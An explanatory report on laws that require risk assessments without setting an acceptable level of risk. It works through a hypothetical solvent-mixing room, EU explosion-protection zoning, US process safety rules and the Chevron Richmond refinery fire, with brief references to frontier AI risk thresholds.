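# Risk assessment duties for AI without an agreed level of acceptable risk

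## What a duty to assess risk asks for, and what a missing threshold leaves undecided

A risk assessment is an organised attempt to find out what could go wrong in an activity, how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and whether that is acceptable. Safety laws have required these assessments for decades from chemical plants, oil platforms and ordinary workshops, and more recently from some developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these laws give no figure for how much risk is too much. A company can therefore assess the risk carefully, file the assessment, and still not know whether the activity is safe enough to continue.

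### The steps of an assessment

Safety specialists distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which most people use interchangeably. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a hazard as the potential of something to cause harm, and a risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone in a stated way. A store of flammable liquid is a hazard, and the risk depends on how much liquid there is, how it is kept, and who works beside it. Describing a risk therefore requires both the likelihood of the harm and its severity.

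*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A hypothetical workshop illustrates each step. In it, twenty people mix solvents in one room, and the vapour can explode.

In planning, the owner decides what the assessment covers, in this case the risk of death by explosion for the 20 workers in this room. This is also when the owner should write down a risk acceptance criterion, a rule in numbers or words for which level of risk is acceptable. In identification, the owner lists ways an explosion could start, such as a spark from a motor or static electricity when someone pours from a drum. Risk analysis turns the list into an estimate, for example that each worker has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of dying in an explosion. Risk evaluation compares that figure with the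 criterion. If the figure is too high, the owner moves to mitigation, perhaps by installing better ventilation, and then estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those measures in place. The owner repeats evaluation and mitigation until the risk is acceptable.

Only evaluation directly uses the criterion for acceptable risk. An engineer can list ignition sources and calculate probabilities without deciding how many deaths are tolerable. Mitigation depends on the criterion indirectly, because somebody has to know when to stop reducing the risk. Without a criterion, the analysis still yields a probability of 1 in 20,000, but nobody can use it to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

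The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), which reproduces the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk assessment as identification, analysis and evaluation together. It defines evaluation as a comparison with risk criteria to determine whether the risk is "acceptable or tolerable". Under this definition, a law that orders only an "assessment" also requires a comparison with criteria that the law doesn't provide. The ISO vocabulary doesn't provide them either. It notes only that criteria can come from standards, laws, policies and other requirements, which is little help to an owner whose law contains none.

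### What 1 in 20,000 does not tell the owner

Suppose a contractor offers the owner of the mixing room a better extraction system, and the owner has to decide whether it is worth buying. With 20 workers who each face a 1 in 20,000 risk of death per year, the expected number of deaths is 20 × 1/20,000 per year, or one per thousand years of operation. That is a small but real chance of killing an employee, and the calculation doesn't show how much preventing that death is worth.

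Comparisons with other jobs don't show whether the risk is acceptable either. In HSE's figures for 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. Counting only explosions, the mixing room is about as dangerous as a building site and nearly twenty times as dangerous as service work. Its total risk is somewhat higher. Both comparisons are correct, so the owner could choose whichever one supports what they want to spend on safety.

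The owner lacks a way to convert the estimate into a judgement. Risk criteria provide one, according to Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen (2015) in *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry*, by translating a number such as one in ten million per year into a label such as "negligible". HSE has published such criteria for deaths at work. It regards a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for almost any group of workers, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Burnup and Smith, two British risk consultants, report that industry widely uses HSE's document to set these boundaries.

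The mixing room's risk falls between them, at a twentieth of the upper figure and fifty times the lower one. In that range HSE expects the owner to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing what each further measure costs against what it achieves. So even with a regulator's published numbers, this owner would still have to work out whether to buy the extraction system. Such thresholds are useful because they settle the worst and the most trivial cases, but they decide less than people sometimes expect.

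### Individual risk, societal risk, and criteria in words

The 1 in 20,000 figure is an individual risk, which is the chance that one particular person, or a hypothetical person in a defined position, comes to harm. Societal risk is the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. HSE treats societal risk as part of a broader category, "societal concerns", which also includes the loss of public trust after a disaster.

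The individual risk does not determine the societal risk. If any explosion in the mixing room kills all 20 workers, each worker faces the stated risk when explosions occur once in 20,000 years. If an explosion kills only one worker, with each equally likely to be the victim, the individual risk is the same when explosions occur once in 1,000 years. The expected number of deaths is also the same, but many people would regard the first case as worse.

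Regulators who share that view often use an FN curve, which plots the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Spouge and colleagues collected the limits that different industries and places apply. In Hong Kong the maximum yearly frequency for process plants is one in a thousand divided by N. In the Netherlands it is one in a thousand divided by N squared, so the limit falls faster as the death toll rises. The table compares the mixing room with several limits, assuming an explosion kills all 20 workers. All the limits except HSE's are for members of the public near a plant, so applying them to staff is only illustrative.

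| Criterion | Limit per year | The mixing room |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit for a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 20 times below |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 times above |
| Flanders, individual member of the public | 1 in 100,000 | 5 times above |
| Netherlands, individual member of the public | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 times above |
| Hong Kong, accident with 20 deaths | 1 in 20,000 | exactly at the limit |
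| Netherlands, accident with 20 deaths | 1 in 400,000 | 20 times above |

Every row uses the same analysis. Spouge and colleagues warn that no societal risk criterion is widely accepted and that authorities often treat FN limits as guidelines, so the last two rows deserve less weight than their precision suggests.

A criterion can also be qualitative. Ziosi and colleagues give the example that no single failure shall cause loss of life. The mixing room would fail this test if the breakdown of one fan were enough to cause a fatal explosion, however rarely fans break down. Other firms use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, and decide in advance which cells call for action. US aviation rules set a quantitative limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing.

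Neither numbers nor words are better in general. Numbers make it possible to compare firms, but only if the estimates are good enough, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that scores can create false precision. Words work where data are scarce or where the harm, such as discrimination, is hard to measure, but whoever rates a hazard "unlikely" or "possible" may be making the whole decision.

### Three ways a law can leave the level open

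A law may require a risk assessment without setting an acceptable level of risk. The mixing-room owner then complies by producing a competent assessment. An inspector can object that it overlooked static electricity, but that duty gives the inspector no basis for objecting that a risk of 1 in 20,000 is too high. British law partly works this way. According to HSE, an employer must make a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, and that phrase refers to the quality of the assessment rather than the size of the risk.

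The same British duty also requires the assessment to identify the measures that will leave risks "adequately controlled", but the law does not define "adequately". Other laws use "acceptable" and "safe" in the same way. Such words set a standard, but the owner may learn what it requires only when a regulator or a court disagrees with her. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, studied American statutes of this type, which they call narrative statutes. These typically order an agency to provide an "ample margin of safety" or to reduce "unreasonable" risks. The wording left officials to choose how much risk to permit, and different offices chose different levels. The study found that standards at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) differed by as much as a factor of a thousand in the cancer risk they permitted,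 and that nothing in the wording of the statutes explained the differences.

The remaining possibility is that the law, or an official code under it, tells the regulated firm to choose the level itself. Ziosi and colleagues point to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, under which developers apply risk acceptance criteria and add a safety margin for uncertainty. In practice, developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that stand in for levels of risk. In aviation, by contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, not the manufacturer. If the mixing-room owner had to choose, her room would pass with a limit of 1 in 10,000 but not with 1 in 100,000. An inspector could hold her to the limit she chose, which isn't possible under a law with no level, but she would have chosen it knowing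 roughly what her room could meet.

### Why legislators leave it open

The US Congress tried to write a number for acceptable risk into law and largely gave up, which suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain why such thresholds are missing. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the original Senate bill for the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 would have closed factories whose emissions gave the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000, and would have required every factory to reach 1 in a million over time. Opponents threatened a filibuster. The final act went back to an "ample margin of safety" and kept 1 in a million mainly as a trigger for further regulation. If the risk from a category of factories still exceeded that level eight years after the first, technology-based standards, the EPA had to write further ones.

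Much of the trouble came from uncertainty in the estimates. Rosenthal and colleagues report that equally plausible assumptions about exposure and dose can produce cancer risk estimates several orders of magnitude apart. A limit of 1 in a million means little if the estimate for the same factory could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100 million depending on the risk model. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a research summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, raises the same difficulty for the most capable AI models. It says that thresholds stated as levels of risk are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably.

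Better science would not remove the disagreement over values. HSE notes that adding up different harms requires weights that nobody has agreed on, such as how much a child's death should count relative to an elderly person's, or a death from cancer relative to one from a less dreaded cause. Someone still has to choose, and the AI summary just mentioned describes regulators as the most legitimate actors to do so. That is an argument against leaving the choice to firms, but it does not make the choice easier for regulators.

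Stating a permitted number of deaths is also awkward. Legislators seldom give this as their reason for leaving out a threshold, so the evidence is indirect. In Britain it took a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which reported in 1986, to recommend that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk. HSE later remarked that this use of the word "tolerable" was new, and has been careful to explain that it means society will live with a risk for the sake of some benefit, not that everyone accepts it. HSE did eventually name a death toll, and treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. But it derived that limit from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had already judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. In the American environmental statutes that Rosenthal and colleagues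 reviewed, the closest thing to a stated level of cancer risk was zero, the only level that permits no deaths. That level came from one reading of the Delaney Clause, a food-safety rule against additives that cause cancer.

Perhaps the most practical reason is the variety of activities that one law covers. HSE itself doubts that the Canvey Island limit is valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The British review that led to the 1974 Health and Safety at Work Act concluded that ever more regulations could not secure safety, and preferred general duties in the statute with more specific standards beneath it. Those standards need not mention risk levels. For many harmful substances, HSE could not work out how likely a given exposure was to cause disease. Where it could identify no safe level and the possible illness was serious, it normally set a maximum concentration in the air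 instead, at whatever level was reasonably practicable in the workplace where control was hardest.

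## Explosion protection: zones and equipment categories in place of a risk limit

If the mixing room is in the European Union, its owner is covered by the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 1999/92/EC* (1999), which sets minimum rules for protecting workers from explosive atmospheres. These are mixtures of air with flammable gas, vapour, mist or dust in which a flame, once lit, spreads through the whole mixture. Safety engineers call the directive ATEX 137, after the French *atmosphères explosibles*. It requires a risk assessment but sets no acceptable level of risk. It does contain a short list the owner can use to choose what kind of motor to buy, and for much of her room that list takes the place of the missing level.

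### What the employer has to assess and write down

Article 4 requires the employer to consider how likely an explosive atmosphere is to occur and how long it would persist, and how likely an ignition source, including static electricity, is to be present and effective. The employer must also consider the installations, substances and processes, how they interact, and the scale of the expected effects. This is ordinary risk analysis, except that the likelihood has two parts, because an explosion requires an explosive atmosphere and an ignition source at the same time.

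Article 3 ranks the possible measures. The employer must prevent explosive atmospheres from forming. Where the activity doesn't allow that, she must avoid igniting them and limit the effects of an explosion to ensure workers' health and safety. Replacing the solvent with a water-based product therefore ranks above buying a spark-free motor, which ranks above building a blast wall.

Under Article 8, the owner must record all this in an "explosion protection document" before work starts and revise it after significant changes. The document must show that she has assessed the explosion risks and will take "adequate measures". No article defines "adequate", and Article 5's requirement that people be able to work "safely" is no more precise. An apparent earlier draft on the website EU Monitor would have required employers to keep the effects of an explosion "within acceptable limits", but the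 adopted text omits that phrase.

### From the frequency of vapour to the choice of motor

The directive's annexes fill the gap. Annex I requires the employer to sort hazardous places into zones by how often and for how long an explosive atmosphere occurs there. Gases, vapours and mists have zones 0, 1 and 2, and dusts have zones 20, 21 and 22. Annex II lists the categories of equipment she may use in each zone. The table below sets this out for the mixing room. Its last column comes from the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission concerning the non-binding guide of good practice* (2003), which the directive required.

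| Zone (gas / dust) | Explosive atmosphere | Likely place in the mixing room | Permitted equipment | When ignition sources must be absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 20 | Continuous, for long periods, or frequent | Inside the mixing vessel | Category 1 | Even in rare malfunctions |
| 1 / 21 | Occasional in normal operation | Around the opening where workers pour solvent | Category 1 or 2 | In normal operation and foreseeable malfunctions |
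| 2 / 22 | Unlikely in normal operation, and brief | A band of floor around zone 1 | Category 1, 2 or 3 | In normal operation |

A level probe inside the vessel has to be category 1, the stirrer motor above the opening at least category 2, and a lamp a little further away at least category 3. Ordinary equipment is enough outside the zones. The owner never needs her estimate of 1 in 20,000, because the required design follows from her judgement of how often vapour is present.

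The zones also help her decide whether to buy the extraction system the contractor offered. *Explosion Safety Document for the ATEX 137 Directive* (Rogers, Broeckmann and Maddison, 2003) gives filling points without extraction as a typical zone 1 and those with extraction as a typical zone 2. If she buys the system, category 3 equipment may be enough around the opening. She can compare the price of extraction plus a simpler motor with the price of a better motor alone, without putting a value on a life. She isn't entirely free to take the cheaper option, because Article 3 ranks preventing the vapour above avoiding the spark.

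### What stands behind an equipment category

The categories come from a separate law for manufacturers, now Directive 2014/34/EU, which replaced Directive 94/9/EC in 2016 and kept its categories. In an ignition hazard assessment, the manufacturer identifies every part of the machine that could ignite an explosive atmosphere and the conditions under which it would do so. A bearing in the stirrer motor, for instance, may stay cool in normal use but overheat when it runs short of oil. Staying cool in normal use is enough for category 3. For category 2, the manufacturer also has to deal with the foreseeable failure, perhaps with a temperature sensor that cuts the power.

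Engineers express the same requirement as fault tolerance, the number of independent faults that the protection can withstand. Category 1 requires a fault tolerance of at least two, category 2 at least one, and category 3 none. This design rule also needs no estimate of deaths. Besides meeting its category's requirements, the motor must keep its surface below the temperature at which the particular solvent ignites.

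The European standard EN 1127-1 contains part of the common method for finding ignition sources. It distinguishes thirteen types, from hot surfaces and static electricity to ultrasound. Where a hot surface could touch an explosive atmosphere, the safety margin depends on the zone, so here too the strictness of the protection depends on how often vapour is present. Eickhoff, Hesener and colleagues (2004), in *ATEX Normung im Bereich der Richtlinie 94/9/EG*, a review of more than 70 standards and drafts, rated EN 1127-1 as only partly matching the requirements of the equipment directive, but noted that the defects behind such ratings were often minor.

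The Commission's guide calls for little calculation. It treats the effects of an explosion as secondary, because explosions can always do great harm, and puts avoiding explosive atmospheres ahead of quantitative methods. The employer works through seven questions, four on whether the room needs protection and three on whether the proposed measures limit the risk to "an acceptable level". The guide doesn't define that level. It comes closest in its test for whether the employer has "reliably" prevented explosive atmospheres. She may answer yes only if she need not allow for an explosion under any operating condition or reasonably foreseeable malfunction. Rogers and colleagues likewise think that in most cases the risk assessment can be a discussion of how often the explosive atmosphere and the ignition source occur, with a justification of the measures.

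American fire codes use a similar combination for dust. The National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 660 requires a dust hazard analysis, which is a systematic review of where dust could burn or explode, what safeguards exist and what more the plant needs. The standard sets no general numerical limit on the remaining risk and relies largely on the protective measures it prescribes.

### Where the tables run out

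The method depends on loosely worded definitions of the zones. If vapour gathers around the mixing vessel for two minutes on each of 230 working days, the definitions don't settle whether that is "occasionally", which makes it zone 1, or "frequently", which makes it zone 0. Some engineers use hours instead. HSE's *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources* gives the most common values: more than 1,000 hours a year for zone 0, between 10 and 1,000 for zone 1, and less than 10 for zone 2. Two minutes a day adds up to under 8 hours a year, which would be zone 2, but the definition of zone 2 excludes vapour that appears every day in normal operation. HSE notes that nobody has officially adopted the hour limits, and considers a purely qualitative judgement adequate for most situations.

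The size of a zone is also a matter of judgement. According to HSE, British law and guidance let employers use any appropriate method to work it out. Rogers and colleagues report that people usually rely on experience, often taking 1 metre around a source of dust and 1 to 3 metres around a source of gas, because an exact simulation isn't worth the effort given the assumptions it involves. Eickhoff and colleagues warned that countries might zone differently when they put the directive into national law, and so require different equipment.

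That freedom matters because zoning an area can require expensive equipment, such as lift trucks certified for explosive atmospheres. HSE expects many employers to try to justify leaving storage compounds unzoned, and it suggests that inspectors check whether a firm has drawn boundaries arbitrarily to avoid awkward places. Zoning too cautiously also causes problems. Someone proposed classifying an entire aircraft hangar as zone 1, although the fuels that would justify this were rarely in use, and then had difficulty finding a floor-cleaning machine certified for that zone. HSE preferred more realistic zones, with special instructions for the rare days when the more volatile fuels were present, to a standing exception for an ordinary machine.

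Some risks fall outside the scheme. Area classification, the sorting into zones, ignores catastrophic failures such as a vessel splitting open. It also doesn't work for a furnace with an open flame, since fuel leaking beside it will reach the flame however well the motors are protected. For these furnaces, HSE relies on sound pipework and on quickly detecting and isolating any leak. According to HSE's *Hazardous area classification and Laboratory operations*, most laboratories have no tradition of zoning and usually control the risks in other ways.

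The zones also don't depend on the consequences of an explosion. Article 4 requires the owner to assess the scale of an explosion, but her assessment doesn't affect which equipment the list requires. Her room gets the same zones whether two people work in it or twenty. Anyone who wants more protection where more people could die has to add it separately, for example by choosing a higher category than the list requires, which HSE mentions as an option.

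The gap in the law is plainest in the list's opening words, which apply the categories only if the explosion protection document "does not state otherwise". An employer may therefore depart from them on the strength of her own risk assessment. Rogers and colleagues take this to permit the unlimited use of old equipment, and even the installation of new equipment built outside the manufacturers' directive, as long as the document shows that it is safe. An employer needs an acceptance criterion only if she departs from the list, because she must then show that her equipment is safe, and the directive does not specify what level of risk counts as safe.

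### The risk level hidden in the categories

If the categories take the place of a risk limit, it should be possible to calculate roughly which limit they imply. *The EC 'SAFEC' Project* (Wilday, Wray and Brown, 2003) describes an attempt by four European laboratories, which wanted to know how reliable a safety device must be when it is relied on to keep electrical equipment from igniting gas. A common example is a system that keeps an enclosure under pressure so that gas can't get in. The laboratories measured reliability in safety integrity levels (SIL), a scale from 1 to 4 on which each step up allows a tenth as many dangerous failures.

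One of their calculations starts from a limit on a person's yearly risk of death, such as 1 in 10,000. They assumed 20 deaths per 100 explosions, so this limit allows one explosion in 2,000 years. For zone 0, they assumed that gas is always present and that the equipment would ignite it without the protection. The protection may therefore fail only once in 2,000 years, which corresponds to SIL 3. For zone 1, they assumed gas is present 10% of the time, so the protection may fail once in 200 years and SIL 2 is enough. For zone 2, with gas present 0.1% of the time, even one failure every two years would meet the limit. SIL 1, the lowest level on the scale, is stricter than that, so it applies as a minimum. The table gives their results for four limits.

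| Limit on yearly risk of death | Zone 0 | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Beyond the scale | SIL 4 | SIL 2 |

The project recommended SIL 3, 2 and 1 for equipment categories 1, 2 and 3, which is the row for 1 in 10,000. Earlier work by the Institute of Petroleum had used 1 in 100,000, which would have made the targets for zones 0 and 1 a step stricter. Wilday and colleagues explain that they wanted targets that fitted published risk criteria and that existing devices could meet. That is a sensible way to write a standard, but it means that the limit partly reflects current practice. The figure also covers only one safety function, so a room with several such devices could carry a higher total risk.

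They checked the result against accident records. About 6,000 pressurised systems had been in use in Britain at any time over 20 years, for a total of more than a billion hours of operation, and the project partners knew of no explosion caused by the failure of one. But if all the systems stood in zone 2, gas would have been present for only about 337,000 of those hours, and the absence of known explosions would support no more than SIL 1.

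The percentages for the zones are based on hour limits like those that HSE lists. Wilday and colleagues report that some industries didn't accept these limits and that the standards bodies considered them but left them out. Standards do refer to safety integrity levels. An example is EN 50495, a standard for safety devices of this kind published by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2010).

### What a petrochemical site found

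*Implementation Experience of ATEX 137 for a Petrochemical Site* (Fearnley and Perbal, 2008) describes how the directive worked at a large complex in Geleen in the Netherlands. Perbal managed industrial safety for the site's owner, SABIC Europe, and Fearnley was a consultant. The company wanted to fit the explosion assessments into its existing risk evaluation procedures. Fearnley and Perbal say this was harder than expected because the directive specifies no criteria for tolerable residual risk.

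The site therefore derived a criterion from the manufacturers' directive: the zone number plus the equipment's fault tolerance had to be at least two. Zone 0 needs equipment that tolerates two faults, zone 1 needs equipment that tolerates one, and zone 2 needs equipment that does not cause ignition in normal operation. The safety integrity level (SIL) of an independent protective system could also count towards the sum. In the mixing room, a zone 1 motor that a single fault could turn into an ignition source gives a sum of one. A SIL 1 gas detector that cuts the motor's power would bring the sum to two. If the motor sparks in normal operation, its fault tolerance counts as minus one, and the room needs a SIL 2 system instead.

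This gave engineers a clear test that did not require a probability of death, and the Dutch Labour Inspectorate accepted the site's general approach. It also let the site put its effort where explosive atmospheres were most common. An estimated 95% of the mechanical equipment in the zones was in zone 2, where 29 generic assessments covered most types. Machines in zones 0 and 1 needed individual assessments, and a further 260 specific assessments were under way when Fearnley and Perbal wrote. Electrical equipment was mostly in order because the site had long bought zone 1 models as standard, and only some pump motors across the complex needed correction. A survey of other ignition sources found more problems, including uninsulated steam pipes hot enough to ignite nearby materials.

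The rule failed for temporary work such as maintenance. The site had intended the people who issue work permits to apply it, but technicians and supervisors found it too complicated, and the site went back to qualitative assessments. These missed some hazards. For example, workers would put up a tent against the weather, and nobody would notice that it cut off the ventilation and so changed the zone. Before the project, the site had reviewed 97 incidents from 14 months and estimated that full compliance would probably have prevented 11 of them. Six of the 11 involved temporary workplaces, where the site's criterion was hardest to use. Fearnley and Perbal give no incident figures from after the project, so the actual reduction in risk is unknown.

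Fearnley and Perbal credit the project with raising explosion safety standards, and praise the training in particular. But they found the explosion protection document, most of which outside contractors compiled, useful only for compliance audits, with no tangible benefit to operations. The Labour Inspectorate had carried out two such audits by then, looking first at roles, training and the zone classifications, and had found no major faults.

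## Process safety: required hazard studies and the measures that must follow

Equipment categories make it less likely that a motor will ignite vapour, but they can't stop a corroded pipe from bursting and releasing the vapour. Process safety is the branch of engineering that aims to prevent such releases and deals with fires, explosions and toxic clouds at plants handling dangerous chemicals. A refinery has too many pipes, vessels and reactions for a short table to cover, so the law relies heavily on the operator's own study of the plant. In the United States, the main federal rule requires the study and leaves the result largely to the operator. In the European Union, the operator must also take "all measures necessary" to prevent a major accident, although the law sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk.

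### The American hazard study

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, adopted the main American rule in 1992. The rule, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers processes with listed chemicals above set quantities, and most processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. It would probably apply to the mixing room if the room were in Texas and held that much solvent.

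Paragraph (e) of the rule requires a process hazard analysis. Before the analysis, the employer collects information about the chemicals and equipment, including the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure and flow. The team that carries out the analysis must have expertise in engineering and in running the process, and must include an employee who knows this particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis. The employer chooses the method from a list that includes checklists, fault trees and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), or uses an equivalent.

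In a HAZOP, the team goes through the plant one section at a time and asks what would happen if conditions departed from the design. In the mixing room, the team might consider too much flow in the line that fills the vessel, which would make solvent spill over the rim and evaporate. The team would note that a high-level alarm guards against this, ask what happens if the alarm fails, and perhaps recommend an automatic shutoff valve.

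Whichever method it uses, the team must address the hazards, any earlier incident that could have been catastrophic, the controls, and what happens when the controls fail. It must also address where buildings and people are located, and human factors such as operator mistakes. It must include a "qualitative evaluation" of how a failure could affect employees. The paragraph does not require a probability, so the owner's estimate of 1 in 20,000 would go beyond what OSHA requires.

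The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations in a timely manner, record how it did so, set a schedule for any work, and tell the affected workers. According to *Regulatory Requirements for PHA Recommendations*, a paper by the consultancy Primatech, OSHA considers a recommendation resolved once the employer has either adopted it or justifiably declined it. A team must update the analysis at least every five years so that it matches the current process.

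### What an inspector can cite

An inspector can cite the mixing-room owner if she has no analysis, if her last one is six years old, if nobody on the team knew the process, or if the team ignored human factors. He can also cite her if she has not responded to the recommendation for a shut-off valve. Other paragraphs of the rule require the employer to document that her equipment complies with recognised good engineering practice, and to correct equipment that falls outside the acceptable limits in her process safety information. A pipe wall thinner than its specified minimum would therefore be a violation, but the rule has no corresponding limit on the chance that someone dies.

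If the analysis is complete and every recommendation has a documented answer, the inspector can't use paragraph (e) to object that the remaining risk is too high. The paragraph requires the employer to "control" the hazards, but it doesn't specify how effective the controls must be. Employers don't have to send their analyses to OSHA, so inspectors usually see one only after an accident or a complaint, or during a rare planned inspection.

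The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, all in or around contractors' trailers, which stood as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the unit that exploded. The OSHA rule requires employers to consider the safety effects of a change to the plant before making it, and the refinery had completed such a review for one trailer. The reviewers attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured its distance from a warehouse, but they didn't analyse the danger of putting it there. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes. Its report *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) says that OSHA issued BP hundreds of citations but none for the poor quality of this review, because completing the review was enough to comply. BP's placement of the trailers also conformed to the industry's recommended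 practice at the time.

### The Chevron Richmond fire

That report is mainly about a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, on 6 August 2012. A 52-inch length of carbon steel pipe burst in the crude unit, where the refinery separates crude oil into lighter and heavier products. The vapour engulfed 19 employees and then caught fire. All 19 escaped, but about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment. Sulphur compounds in the hot oil had slowly eaten away the pipe wall. This process is called sulfidation corrosion, and every refinery that processes crude oil has to deal with it.

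Chevron's specialists knew about this corrosion. In the ten years before the fire, they repeatedly recommended inspecting every component of the carbon steel piping at risk, but management didn't carry this out. After an inspection, there was also a recommendation to replace the piping with 9-Chrome, a steel that resists this corrosion much better. Chevron's 2006 review of that change limited it to a small section, and the length that later burst stayed in service. In January 2007, the same kind of corrosion caused another pipe in the crude unit to fail, and the resulting fire injured a worker. Chevron told the county that it had upgraded the unit's piping in response, but it had replaced only the piece that failed.

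The required hazard analysis came two years later. The 2009 team examined the line that would burst in 2012, but didn't identify corrosion as a possible cause of a leak or rupture. For the unit as a whole, it listed safeguards such as metallurgy that minimised corrosion, effective maintenance and inspection, and extra thickness in the pipe walls, without checking whether any of them worked. The company's corrosion experts weren't on the team. Paragraph (e) and its Californian equivalent oblige the employer to resolve the team's recommendations, but the team couldn't make recommendations about corrosion it hadn't found.

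California enforces its own version of the federal rule through its Division of Occupational Safety and Health (Cal/OSHA). Before the fire, Cal/OSHA had carried out three planned inspections of the refinery without issuing a citation. Afterwards it issued 25 and proposed fines of nearly $1 million. Only one citation concerned the hazard analysis. In it, Cal/OSHA said the team hadn't adequately considered hazards from neighbouring units. None of the citations concerned the untested safeguards or the decision to replace only part of the piping.

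Two other citations alleged that Chevron hadn't followed a voluntary industry guideline on sulfidation corrosion. The guideline uses "should" throughout and never "shall", and CSB doubted that the citations would survive a challenge. The stated purpose of California's rule was to eliminate risks "to a substantial degree", but that wording was in an introductory section that inspectors couldn't enforce. State law also lacked the general duty clause that federal law has as a fallback.

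The CSB concluded that a company could comply with the federal and Californian rules by completing the required activities, without having to reduce risk to any particular extent. A hazard analysis could satisfy the rules and still leave a major hazard poorly controlled. The CSB recommended a system based on the "safety case", which Britain, Australia and other countries use. Under this system, the operator of a hazardous plant argues in writing that it has reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and the regulator can reject the argument.

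### How far the case supports that conclusion

A numerical limit on risk would probably not have prevented this fire. The 2009 team didn't know that corrosion threatened the pipe, so any probability it calculated for a rupture would have been too low, and the pipe might well have met the limit. A duty to take practicable measures would have been more likely to prevent the fire. Chevron's staff had already proposed a better steel, and a regulator enforcing that duty could have required the company to install it or explain why it would not.

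Some of what went wrong was organisational, and a different legal duty might not have changed it. One commenter, in a document on the website Truthout, pointed out that parts of Chevron understood the hazard and had specified controls for it. The failure occurred between the inspection departments and the people planning maintenance shutdowns, and the commenter thought it was just as likely under a safety case.

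Industry objected to the proposal more generally. BIC Magazine's *CSB throws out safety case regime for CA refineries* reports that the American Petroleum Institute (API) lobbied against it, as did the Western States Petroleum Association, whose president, Catherine Reheis-Boyd, said the changes could "inject a high level of complexity and confusion" into existing safety programmes. In comments on a separate investigation of the Macondo offshore blowout, API (2014) complained that the Board had presented nothing to support a sudden shift to the safety case, and pointed to the industry's own standards and third-party audits. However, a Shell representative had told the Board in 2010 that the company had used safety cases around the world since 2002, and that the most valuable part was having to demonstrate effective controls.

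API's complaint about the evidence is partly justified. CSB cites a finding by the insurer Swiss Re that financial losses from incidents were three times as high at American refineries as at refineries in a group of countries that includes Japan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt as well as European ones. With that mix of countries, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety case. The report also cites a fall in the number of offshore oil and gas leaks in Britain and Norway. This evidence is more relevant, but it comes from a different kind of installation.

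Staffing also makes the two systems harder to compare, because better-staffed regulators could account for part of any difference in results. At the time of the fire, Cal/OSHA had seven inspectors and a manager for the nearly 1,700 plants covered by its process safety rule, and only one of the eight had a technical degree. Britain had 1,381 front-line inspectors for all kinds of workplaces, including about 950 major-hazard sites. CSB itself warns that a safety case becomes a meaningless document without competent examination.

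### What California and the EPA require

The three members of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) could not agree on the safety case when they voted in January 2014, and declined to accept the staff's report. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the Board eventually recommended that California require refineries to reduce risk to a goal of as low as reasonably practicable "or similar", and have competent regulators review the refineries' hazard analyses.

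California's separate rule for refineries took effect in October 2017, and several of its requirements correspond closely to what went wrong at Richmond. A refinery must now carry out a damage mechanism review, a study of how corrosion, cracking and similar processes could weaken its equipment. It must also document how effective its safeguards are, whereas the 2009 team only had to list them. In another analysis, it must rank possible measures by effectiveness, with removing the hazard at the top, to encourage managers to choose the stronger ones. After an incident that was major or could have become so, it must look for root causes.

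The rule doesn't require refineries to send their analyses to Cal/OSHA routinely, or Cal/OSHA to review or inspect them, although it has the power to do so. The CSB nevertheless closed its recommendation in July 2021 as an "acceptable alternative". It describes the new rule as aiming to reduce risks "to the greatest extent feasible", which gives inspectors more to enforce than the old rule did. The rule still doesn't set a level of risk at which a refinery may stop, because feasibility depends on what the refinery can do rather than on how many people might die.

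The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, the Risk Management Program, which also protects people outside the plant. Its strictest tier largely copies OSHA's requirements. The company must also send the EPA a plan that includes its five-year accident history and a worst-case release scenario. The CSB notes that the EPA doesn't approve these plans or assess how far they reduce risk. According to the EPA's inspector general, more than half of the plants identified as high-risk had never had an on-site inspection or audit by 2009. Among those the EPA itself was responsible for, 151 uninspected plants could each affect 100,000 people or more in a worst-case release.

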